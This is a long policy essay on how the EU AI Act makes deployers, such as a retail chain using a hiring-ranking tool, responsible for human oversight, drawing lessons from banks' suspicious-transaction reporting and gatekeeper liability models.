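# Making deployers responsible for human oversight of AI: what delegated enforcement shows

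## Deployers, delegated enforcement and the three possible results

Laws increasingly require organisations that use AI, such as employers, banks and hospitals, to have people monitor the system and step in when it errs. An organisation that neglects this may have to pay a fine. Governments have relied on similar duties for decades. Banks must look out for money launderers, employers for workers without the right immigration status, and drug distributors for suspicious orders of opioids. In each case a private body polices a risk under threat of penalty, and how these bodies responded gives some guide to how users of AI will respond.

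A retail chain in the European Union that hires several thousand shop workers a year might buy software that reads the applications and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then invites the highest-ranked applicants to interview. A software company built the tool and the chain uses it, but the tool's mistakes harm the applicants. A woman who spent two years out of work with an illness may rank near the bottom for a reason unrelated to her ability to do the job. If the chain had nobody in a position to notice, it could have to pay a fine.

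The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, calls the software company the provider and the chain the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. None of the article's 68 definitions covers the person whom a system ranks in ordinary use.

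Software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system, the Act's term for AI in a listed sensitive use (hiring, credit, policing and others) or in a regulated product. High-risk systems carry the strictest duties, and Article 26 sets out those that apply to deployers. Under *Chapter XII*, which covers penalties, a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers face the same ceiling. For a chain that turns over €2 billion a year, the maximum is €60 million. No regulator can impose such a fine on our retailer yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for hiring tools and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027.

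The most important duty here is human oversight, which means people monitoring an AI system with the knowledge, time and authority to question, override or stop it. The Act is more detailed on this than most laws. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce looser requirements for human involvement. Article 14 of the Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, spot anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. A recruiter shows this bias if they read the note about the illness, see that it explains the gap, and still leave the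 applicant at the bottom of the list.

### Why governments enlist private bodies

Delegated enforcement means requiring a private organisation, under threat of penalty, to detect or prevent harmful conduct by other people or by a machine. It is part of what criminologists call responsibilisation, in which the state passes a task of control to private people and organisations but keeps the power to blame them. Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, described its rise in British crime policy. Crime had stayed high for so long that officials began to admit the state could not control it alone, and from the mid-1980s the government tried to get others to help. It persuaded carmakers to make cars more secure, encouraged insurers to offer discounts in areas with Neighbourhood Watch schemes, and showed city-centre firms how the fear of crime hurt their trade.

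Nearly all of this was persuasion. Garland reports only occasional proposals for anything more coercive, such as making shops bear the cost of prosecuting shoplifters. Where the strategy worked, it extended central government's reach rather than shrinking the state. But Engstad and Evans, two researchers whom Garland quotes, blamed the failure of many crime-control efforts on the lack of any means to ensure that the people concerned accepted their responsibilities and carried them out. A fine provides a means of enforcement that persuasion lacks.

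The standard answer to when it makes sense to add the fine comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, who wrote in 1986 about financial wrongdoing and the lawyers and accountants whose help it needs. Such people are gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can block harm by refusing their service or cooperation, as a bank can by refusing an account. *Comparative Perspectives on Gatekeeper Regulation under Chinese Securities Law* (Zi, 2020) describes Kraakman's definition as one of two that scholars widely accept. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes his four conditions for making gatekeepers liable. The retail chain meets some of these conditions much better than others.

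- The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter it. Nobody can deter software. A regulator can deter its provider, though, so the argument for enlisting the chain as well has to rest on errors that only the chain is placed to see, in its own applicants and its own shops.
- Private incentives to guard the gate must be missing or inadequate. The chain wants good staff, but it loses almost nothing when it turns away a good applicant and hires the equally good one behind her.
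- The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and wherever else they could take their business. Nothing forces the chain to follow a ranking. Whether its recruiter can tell a bad ranking from a good one is much less certain.
- Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. This looks like the hardest condition for AI to meet. A recruiter who reads every application afresh is doing the very work that the chain bought the tool to save.

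Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper's new duties can damage its relations with people who have done nothing wrong. He distinguished several roles, which Zittrain summarizes. Whistleblowers alert the authorities to possible wrongdoing, bouncers refuse to deal with parties who look bad on some simple measure, and chaperones use a deep, continuing relationship with a client to monitor and influence its conduct. A bank that reports a strange transfer is a whistleblower, and a landlord who turns away a tenant without papers is a bouncer. Human oversight of AI is much more demanding because it requires something close to a chaperone, someone who knows the system well enough to judge its output case by case.

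Regulators have still kept extending the idea. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) describes firms that must include in their contracts a right to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those they find in breach. Van Loo presents this as a promising tool for regulators short of resources, but warns that bad design would create a large area of unaccountable authority. A more basic worry, raised by Tuch in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), is that law firms, investment banks and accountants who face liability for their clients' wrongs may care more about escaping that liability than about preventing the wrongs. They also depend on those clients for their income.

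### Three results and their outward signs

A firm under such a duty can respond by checking properly, by refusing anything risky, or by producing paperwork. Two kinds of error help to tell these responses apart: misses, which let harmful cases through, and false alarms, which stop or report harmless ones.

Real scrutiny is case-by-case checking that changes outcomes by catching errors while letting sound cases through. At the retail chain, an outside observer would find recruiters overriding some of the rankings, and would find that the overridden rankings were wrong. The override rate alone doesn't show whether those rankings were wrong. If the tool misranks 20 applicants in every 1,000 and the recruiters override 20 rankings in every 1,000, they may still have picked the wrong 20. A rate near zero is also ambiguous, since it could come from an excellent tool or from a recruiter who approves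 everything without checking. To learn more, the observer needs to measure how many of a known number of errors the recruiters catch, for instance by slipping in some applications that the tool is known to misrank.

Defensive over-restriction means refusing, blocking or reporting whole classes of mostly legitimate cases to avoid blame for the few bad ones. Its sign is a rise in refusals of legitimate cases. This rise is hard to observe because a refused customer never gets the chance to prove harmless, so an observer may have to infer the false alarms from the breadth of the refusals. With AI, the chain might also protect itself by rejecting the ranking tool instead of the applicants, who would then go back to a human reader. Whether they are worse off depends on whether the tool, despite its errors, ranked people better than the recruiters do.

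Paper compliance means producing the documents, roles and sign-offs that a rule requires without any checking that could change the outcome. The files are complete, with a named overseer, a training certificate and a signature beside every ranking, but the list of interviewees is the same one the tool would have produced without an overseer. An inspector who reads only the files will take this for real scrutiny. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that ordinary compliance tests cannot readily establish whether oversight is effective. It is easier to check whether the overseer has a certificate, so the inspector's mistake is easy to make under Article 14.

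### One fine, three results

A firm interested only in money could reach any of the three results under the same fine, as an example with invented numbers shows. The differences between firms therefore need not come from character, with conscientious firms checking and cynical ones filing paperwork.

Suppose each case a firm accepts earns it $200, and one case in a hundred is harmful. If the firm accepts a harmful case, the authorities discover it one time in ten, and the fine is $1,000,000. For the retail chain, the $200 might be the labour cost the tool saves on one vacancy, a harmful case would be an unlawful rejection, and refusing the case would mean filling the vacancy without the tool.

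A firm that accepts everything unchecked faces an expected fine on each case of

0.01 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,

and so loses $800 on average. It will look for something better, and what it finds depends on the quality of the checks it can buy.

If a $50 check catches 90% of harmful cases, the expected fine drops to $100. The firm then keeps $200 − $50 − $100 = $50 a case, so checking is profitable.

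If the $50 check catches only half of the harmful cases, the expected fine is still $500, and the firm loses $350 on average on each case it checks and accepts. Refusing a case loses it only that business, so it refuses the whole class, although 99 in every 100 cases are harmless.

Suppose a $5 file, with the right forms and signatures, is a complete defence against the fine. The file alone leaves the firm $195. Adding the good check would reduce that to $145, so even a firm with an excellent check available has no financial reason to use it.

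Over 10,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, the choices come out like this:

| What the firm does | Harmful cases let through | Harmless cases refused | Firm's expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unchecked | 100 | 0 | −$8,000,000 |
| Checks, catching 90% | 10 | 0 | +$500,000 |
| Checks, catching half | 50 | 0 | −$3,500,000 |
| Refuses the whole class | 0 | 9,900 | $0 |
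| Keeps a file that is a full defence | 100 | 0 | +$1,950,000 |

The file lets through exactly as many harmful cases as no oversight at all, and it is the most profitable line in the table.

A bigger fine does not necessarily lead to more checking. With the weak check, checking is the firm's best option only when the fine is between $100,000 and $300,000. Below that range the firm accepts everyone unchecked, and above it the firm refuses everyone. So if the fine is $1,000,000, a regulator who wanted more checking from this firm would have to cut the fine or help the firm get a better check. At that fine, a $50 check must catch more than 85% of harmful cases to be a better option for the firm than refusal. Even the good check stops being worth its price once the fine passes $1,500,000. Zittrain cites a similar legal argument by Assaf Hamdani that strict liability, which applies whether or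 not the gatekeeper was at fault, would deter online services too much.

The paperwork result, however, is fairly fragile. If inspectors look beyond the file and impose the fine anyway in one discovered case out of ten, the file alone leaves the firm $95, while the file and the good check together leave it $135. Adding the check becomes the more profitable choice at about one case in eighteen, so a regulator could make checking worthwhile without distrusting every file, provided that a good check exists.

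These calculations assume that the firm has no reputation to lose, either for letting harm through or for turning honest people away. I have ignored the margin the firm loses on the harmful cases that the good check stops, which is under $2 a case. I have also assumed that no check ever raises a false alarm, which favors the check, since one that also turned away a quarter of the harmless cases would use up the whole $50 profit. The firm in this example cares only about averages, but a small company that could not survive one $1,000,000 fine might refuse cases that a large one would check. The firm's accounts also exclude the losses of the people it refuses. Economists have built fuller models of such choices, including Előd Takáts's model of banks that report suspicious transactions.

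The sums also use the same fine for a missed case whether or not the firm looked. Early American internet law worked differently, as Zittrain recounts. In 1991 the online service CompuServe won a defamation case over a newsletter in one of its libraries because the court believed, wrongly, that CompuServe could not screen what people uploaded. Its rival Prodigy billed itself as a family service and removed objectionable messages. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, with a heavier responsibility for what its users wrote. The judge acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the ruling by statute in 1996.

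## The EU AI Act's oversight duties for deployers

The AI Act splits human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to oversee it. The Union amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments moved the dates and loosened some neighbouring duties but did not change the wording of these two articles.

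### What the provider must build

Besides understanding the system's limits, spotting anomalies and staying aware of automation bias, an overseer under Article 14 must be able to:

- interpret its output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all;
- stop the system, with a button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

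The provider has to enable these only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds some measures into the product. The retail chain's ranking tool might, for example, hide an applicant's rank until the recruiter has read the application. The provider leaves other measures to the deployer, such as rereading some low-ranked applications each week. The chain learns of these from the instructions for use, which must also give the tool's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the tool performs for particular groups of people.

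Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. Article 14 then directs human oversight in particular at the risks that remain. So the recruiter has to catch the errors that the engineers could not remove, which are probably harder to notice than the average error.

Article 14 prescribes a checking procedure only for remote biometric identification systems, not for other systems such as hiring tools. Remote biometric identification systems identify people, typically at a distance, by their faces or other bodily features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

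### Article 26, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. Under paragraph 2, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter, for example, needs competence to recognise a bad ranking and authority to change it. Support presumably includes time, though the paragraph does not mention it. Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so a deployer with 50,000 job applications decides whether two recruiters or twenty oversee them.

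Paragraph 4 requires the deployer to ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, as far as it controls those data. An application form with room only for the last two years' jobs would probably fail this requirement, because it would omit the entire work history of an applicant who was ill throughout that period.

Paragraph 5, which has the heaviest consequences, requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and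 the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants could qualify. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already bind them.

Paragraph 6 requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. An employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace (paragraph 7). Public authorities must register their use and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database (paragraph 8). Deployers that must carry out a data protection impact assessment under EU data protection law must use the provider's information in it (paragraph 9).

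Paragraph 10 applies to police who run biometric identification on recorded material while searching for a suspect. They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and they may not take an adverse decision based on the system's output alone. These rules are much stricter than the retailer's duties. Paragraph 11 requires deployers of systems in the listed sensitive uses to tell people when those systems make or assist decisions about them, so the retailer must inform its applicants. Paragraph 12 requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities.

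Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI in an informed way. It applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, and has been in force since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of literacy. Since the 2026 amendments, they need only take measures to support its development and are expressly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual, so a firm can comply by running a course even if some staff learn nothing from it. The stricter wording of Article 26 still applies to the overseers of high-risk systems.

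### Impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The retail chain would not have to make this assessment for its hiring tool, but a town council using the same tool would.

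The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms they could suffer. It also describes its human oversight measures and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template that the Commission's AI Office must develop.

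Article 27 requires a council to describe its oversight in a written assessment, but not to show that an overseer has ever caught an error. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to, or copy in, relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment. This reduces duplicated work, but it also makes it easier to complete the document without fresh thought. Still, a council that has to name the people at risk may find a problem it would otherwise have missed, and it must update the assessment when circumstances change.

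### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. It then takes on all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act.

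If the chain uses a general-purpose chatbot instead of the specialist tool to rank its applicants, its position depends on how the chatbot's maker presents the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. If the maker presents the chatbot as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. The maker is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the chain remains a deployer. Excluding hiring in the terms of service does not help the maker if its sales materials promote the chatbot for hiring.

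If the maker clearly and consistently excludes hiring, the chain changes the chatbot's purpose by using it for hiring anyway, and so becomes a provider. It must then document and assess a model that it did not build. Ordinarily, the maker, as the original provider, would have to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and made refusing to help punishable by a fine. But a maker that has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk does not have to help, so the chain would be wise to stop using the chatbot for hiring.

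The rule on substantial modification could also discourage deployers from improving their oversight. A change counts as substantial only if the provider did not plan for it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose, so moving a button does not count. But a chain that wants to retrain the tool on its own corrected rankings would need legal advice first. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

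### Which systems fall under the duties

Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, so a firm could try to avoid it by arguing that a human makes the real decision. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls within the listed sensitive uses, and a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring that a person take part. A recruiter's involvement therefore does not change the classification of a system that ranks candidates, even if the recruiter has full power to reverse the ranking. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* also warns employers that a person's formal place in the process may not be enough.

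The Act exempts systems in the listed uses if they do not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that people make later. The ranking tool meets none of these conditions. The European Commission regards ranking as more than a procedural task and a specific recommendation as more than preparation. A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting their performance at work, is always high-risk.

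The draft also comes close to defining real scrutiny. Software that compares finished decisions with past patterns can qualify for the exemption only if nobody changes a decision based on its output without "proper" human review. The Commission explains that this review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and consider the evidence behind the original decision together with the software's result. The software must also provide information about any discrepancy it flags. A recruiter would meet this standard by rereading the ill woman's application alongside the tool's ranking, but not by just clicking "confirm". However, the explanation applies only to that exemption and does not set a general standard for overseers under Article 26.

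The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. An exemption removes the deployer's duties under Article 26 along with the provider's own main duties. Providers have a commercial reason to interpret the exemptions broadly, since a hiring product that needs no overseer is easier to sell. As a safeguard, they must document the assessment and register the system in the EU database, where the Commission encourages buyers to look it up. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

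One of the Commission's examples shows that delegating enforcement can take an AI system out of the high-risk law enforcement category. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to look acts on its own behalf, not on behalf of the police, so its system falls outside the category. AI that a police force uses to profile suspects would be covered.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 July 2026, cover only classification. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and the Commission wrote in the draft that guidance on deployers' obligations would follow. Without that guidance, a firm has to work out for itself how much competence is "necessary".

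### The postponement

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for hiring and the other listed uses to 2 December 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have begun. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the delay partly to trouble with the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

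Many systems will stay outside the duties for longer. If a system reaches the market before the new date, the duties apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. If a provider first sold a ranking tool in November 2027, for example, the chain could use it in 2029 without any duties under Article 26, as long as the design had not changed significantly. Providers update software often, so this exemption may not last long for any one tool, but it gives them a reason to launch early and change little. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

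No data can exist yet on the results of Article 26, so the only evidence from the Act itself is its text and the incentives it creates.

### What regulators can punish and what they can see

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to "small mid-caps", a new category of somewhat larger firms that Orrick describes as having fewer than 750 employees. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million instead of €15 million. This ceiling does not cover Article 4, on staff AI literacy, or Article 27, on impact assessments, so penalties for breaching them depend on each member state's rules. Member states also decide whether and how far public authorities can be fined. Giving authorities misleading information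 carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The chain can be fined for breaching a duty, but wrongly rejecting an applicant does not automatically prove a breach. The chain breaches Article 26 if it appoints no overseer, appoints one without authority, throws away the logs, or keeps using the system after it has reason to suspect a danger. If a competent, trained recruiter misses the ill woman's bad ranking, the chain may have fully complied. She might still have a claim under discrimination law, which has a different test and a different penalty.

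This makes good paperwork valuable, though not a complete defence. When setting a fine, an authority must consider the technical and organisational measures the firm had put in place, whether the firm was negligent, how many people it harmed, and whether it reported the problem itself. A training register and a written procedure would help the chain on the first point, even if the recruiters had approved every ranking without reading it.

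An inspector can verify some of the duties much more easily than others:

| Duty under Article 26 | What an inspector can readily see | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Written procedures that match them | What recruiters do on a busy day |
| Assign competent, trained and authorised people | Names, job descriptions, certificates | Whether they would recognise a bad ranking, and whether a manager would back them |
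| Use suitable input data | Application forms and data descriptions | Relevant facts that never reach the system |
| Monitor and report | Review schedules, reports sent | Problems that nobody noticed |
| Keep logs | Files covering at least six months | Why the overseer accepted an output |
| Inform workers and applicants | Copies of the notices | Very little, since giving notice is the whole duty |

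The logs are the most promising item because they record what happened rather than what the firm planned. But the Act sets their minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where they must identify the people who verified each match. For other systems, Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The provider's design determines whether a hiring tool's logs show that the recruiter opened the application, or how long they spent on it. Even a log that recorded ten minutes of reading would not show that the recruiter could tell a bad ranking from a good one. A test with planted errors could show that, but Article 26 does not expressly require one.

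A firm may also have a reason not to run such a test. Suppose the chain plants 100 misranked applications and its recruiters catch 30. It now has evidence that its overseers may lack the necessary competence. If the errors point to discrimination, it may also have to suspend the tool and report to the authorities. A competitor that never ran the test has no such evidence and keeps using its tool. The online service Prodigy was in a similar position when its decision to screen messages increased its liability for them.

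The Act gives deployers some reason to look for problems. Failing to monitor is itself a breach, and a firm that reports its own problem can expect the authority to take this into account. But a deployer must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions do not mention testing overseers with planted errors, it would be hard to fault a firm that never does so. A provider that wrote such a test into its instructions would therefore improve oversight more than most training courses could.

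Applicants and employees may expose some of what inspectors miss. The chain must tell applicants that it uses the tool, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it. Anyone can complain to the authority, and EU whistleblower protection covers employees who report breaches. A recruiter who knows that nobody reads the applications is probably a better source than any file. The rejected woman is in a weaker position because the explanation covers only her own case, not how the tool ranked the other applicants.

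### Whether deployers are the right people to ask

The argument for placing duties on deployers is that they control things the provider cannot. The provider of the ranking tool does not hire the chain's recruiters, set their targets or decide whether someone who overrides forty rankings in a week gets praise or a warning. It also does not know that a large employer near one of the shops closed last year, leaving many good local applicants with a gap in their work history. If the law bound only providers, the chain could give its recruiters eight seconds per applicant, however good the provider's override button was. The Act reflects this division of control by limiting the provider's risk management to risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce.

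The deployer cannot inspect the model. It has to monitor the system using the provider's instructions for use, which include accuracy figures that the provider produced. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the law is needed partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a particular decision. A recruiter faces that difficulty with every ranking. Under the 2026 amendments, a firm that becomes a provider through Article 25 can normally obtain information about failure modes and technical access for testing from the original provider. An ordinary deployer has to oversee the same kind of system every day but has no equivalent right to access for testing.

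A single deployer also sees too few cases to notice a rare error. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chain receives 50,000 applications a year, 500 of them from people returning to work after a long illness, and the tool wrongly places one in ten of these people near the bottom. Each of the chain's twenty recruiters would handle 2,500 applications a year and see two or three of the 50 errors. Even an attentive recruiter would struggle to see a pattern. A provider with forty such customers would have 2,000 such errors in its combined data, but it would see only applications and scores, and would not learn which scores were wrong unless its customers reported back.

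So neither party can do the job alone, and Article 26 does provide for deployers to report information back to providers. It is doubtful that they will. The chain has to notice an error before it can report it, and a report may lead to questions about the chain's own oversight. The provider also writes the instructions that the chain must follow. It could require a trained recruiter to compare every ranking with the full application, knowing that few customers will do so, and then blame the customer when something goes wrong. Article 9 limits this tactic by requiring providers to reduce risks through design first, but an authority would have to show that a better design was feasible.

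On balance, there is a strong case for giving deployers some duty, because no one else controls the recruiters' time and authority, but a much weaker one for relying on them to discover faults in the model. Article 26 imposes such a duty and also relies on deployers to find faults, in the same few paragraphs and under the same fine.

### AI agents

The division becomes harder to maintain with AI agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, often using other software, with little human direction. A ranking tool used in hiring produces a list for a person to act on, but an agent might search for candidates, write to them, score their answers, book interviews and send the rejections.

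Under the European Commission's draft, such an agent can be high-risk. The Commission treats linked components that together serve a listed use as a single system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. So a company cannot avoid the duties by splitting a hiring agent into a document sorter, a scheduler and a letter writer, each harmless by itself.

It is less clear how anyone would oversee the agent. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which is only useful if the person knows that a situation has arisen. With the ranking tool, the recruiter can decide whether to override each ranking. The agent may take dozens of steps between the recruiter's checks, and an early mistake, such as misreading a date, can affect all the later steps. By the time the recruiter sees the result, the applicant may have received her rejection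 and taken another job, in which case reversing the output would be of little use.

The stop button poses a similar problem, because "a halt in a safe state" usually has a plain meaning for a factory machine but is harder to define for a hiring agent. If a recruiter halts the agent halfway through, 300 people may have interview invitations, 200 may have rejections and another 500 may have heard nothing, all based on scores that are no longer trusted. Someone would have to decide in advance what a safe state is for a half-finished round of recruitment, and build the agent so that it can reach one.

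Article 14 can be read as not requiring supervision of every step. Its measures must be proportionate and suited to the system's level of autonomy, so the provider could comply by restricting what the agent may do. For example, the provider could let the agent search, score and schedule freely, but hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it. This reading seems workable, and it puts the check before the step that does the most harm. But the recruiter must then either judge each rejection from a record of the agent's work produced by the agent's own software, or read the whole application and lose much of the saving from using the agent.

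## Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

Banks have a long record of delegated enforcement, which deployers under Article 26 do not yet have. They monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to a state body called a financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes the useful ones to investigators. In the United States, this unit is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and the banks' reports are called suspicious activity reports.

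American banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. Launderers get round this rule by splitting a large deposit into several smaller ones, so in 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files on its own judgement. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that officials left the word "suspicious" vague on purpose so that launderers could not learn what counted as suspicious, but this meant that banks could not learn it either.

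A bank that fails to report suspicious transactions can face large penalties. Riggs Bank paid $25 million in the mid-2000s and AmSouth Bank $50 million. Formally, regulators punish a bank for lacking proper detection procedures, but they judge those procedures by whether the bank reported the transactions that later looked suspicious. No regulator fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer, and Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, note that American law also protects the bank if the customer sues. One such false alarm concerned Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. A false alarm therefore takes the bank little more than the time to fill in the form, which FinCEN put at between half an hour and three hours.

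### How a report loses its meaning

Takáts's model follows a single transaction through five steps.

1. The transaction is either money laundering, with probability α (the prior), or legitimate.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, which is correct with probability δ (the precision).
3. The bank decides whether to report, which costs it some staff time.
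4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering and the bank had not reported it, the government fines the bank.

A bank that monitors can work out how likely laundering is after each signal:

after a high signal: αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

after a low signal: α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

The denominator of each fraction is the overall chance of that signal. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Among 10,000 transactions, 100 are laundering, and 90 of these give a high signal, but 990 of the 9,900 legitimate transactions also do. So 90 of the 1,080 transactions with a high signal are laundering, or about 8.3%. Of the 8,920 with a low signal, 10 are laundering, or about 0.1%.

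If the bank reports only high signals, a report raises the government's estimate of the chance of laundering from 1% to 8.3%. If the bank reports everything, the estimate stays at 1%, just as it would if the bank reported nothing.

The government's effort depends on this percentage. Takáts measures effort as the probability of finding out the truth about a transaction, and assumes that its cost rises with the square of the effort. The best effort is then qρh / 2k, where q is the chance of laundering, h the harm it does, ρ the share of that harm which a prosecution makes good, and k the cost of investigating. With an invented value of 6 for ρh / 2k, the results are:

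| What the bank reports | Reports per 10,000 transactions | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | Launderers prosecuted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no reports | 6 |
| High signals only | 1,080 | 8.3% | 45 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 1% | 6 |

In all three cases the government finds out the truth about 600 transactions. It catches far more launderers in the middle row because it can use the reports to choose which transactions to investigate.

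### When a fine is too high

A bank with a low signal compares the cost of reporting a transaction with the expected cost of not reporting it. If a report costs $100, the expected cost of not reporting is the fine multiplied by the 0.11% probability that the transaction is laundering and the 0.67% probability that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transaction. The two costs are equal when the fine is about $13.3 million, and the bank reports every transaction if the fine is higher.

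The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 a transaction, monitoring and reporting the high signals costs the bank an average of $20.80 a transaction, and the bank will do it only if the fine is at least about $344,000. The bank does what the government wants when the fine is between this floor and the ceiling.

The wide gap between the floor and the ceiling depends on a good signal. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the floor is about $208,000 and the ceiling about $373,000. A bank that is bad at telling launderers from honest customers starts to report everyone at a lower fine than a better bank would. If the signal is this weak and monitoring costs $60 instead of $10, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

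Takáts proposed two main remedies, lower fines and a fee for each report. In the last example, a $25 fee is just enough to make some fines work again, because the bank now loses more by reporting a transaction it believes is harmless. The government could return the fees to the banks as a group, so that the industry paid nothing overall. He also suggested promising banks with good reporting records a period free of fines.

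A more surprising result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder. Investigators are more likely to discover an unreported transaction, so the same fine deters the bank more. By this reasoning, Congress should have cut fines in 2001, but the US Patriot Act raised them.

Deployers of AI are less likely than banks to flood the authorities with reports, because a deployer that reports a dangerous system must also stop using it, whereas a bank can report a customer and keep the account open. Deployers seem more likely to fail by not reporting. Warnings inside the organisation, however, are easy to raise, so a recruiter who fears blame could flag every ranking for a manager's attention, and the manager would learn nothing from the flags.

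### The American record up to 2004

Takáts found the pattern he expected in American figures. Fines and restitution payments of all kinds rose six-fold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing". It feared that banks had come to see filing more reports, whether or not the transactions were suspicious, as the key to staying out of trouble.

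The figures fit the model, but they are a handful of annual totals for one country, with no comparison group, and other explanations fit them too. The timing fits the model less well, since prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN started imposing fines. Investigators may have moved to terrorism cases after September 2001. Prosecutors may have preferred to charge the underlying crime, because the figures count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. The reports may even have deterred launderers from using banks. Takáts relied on estimates that the volume of laundering had stayed about the same, but he conceded that nobody can measure it precisely.

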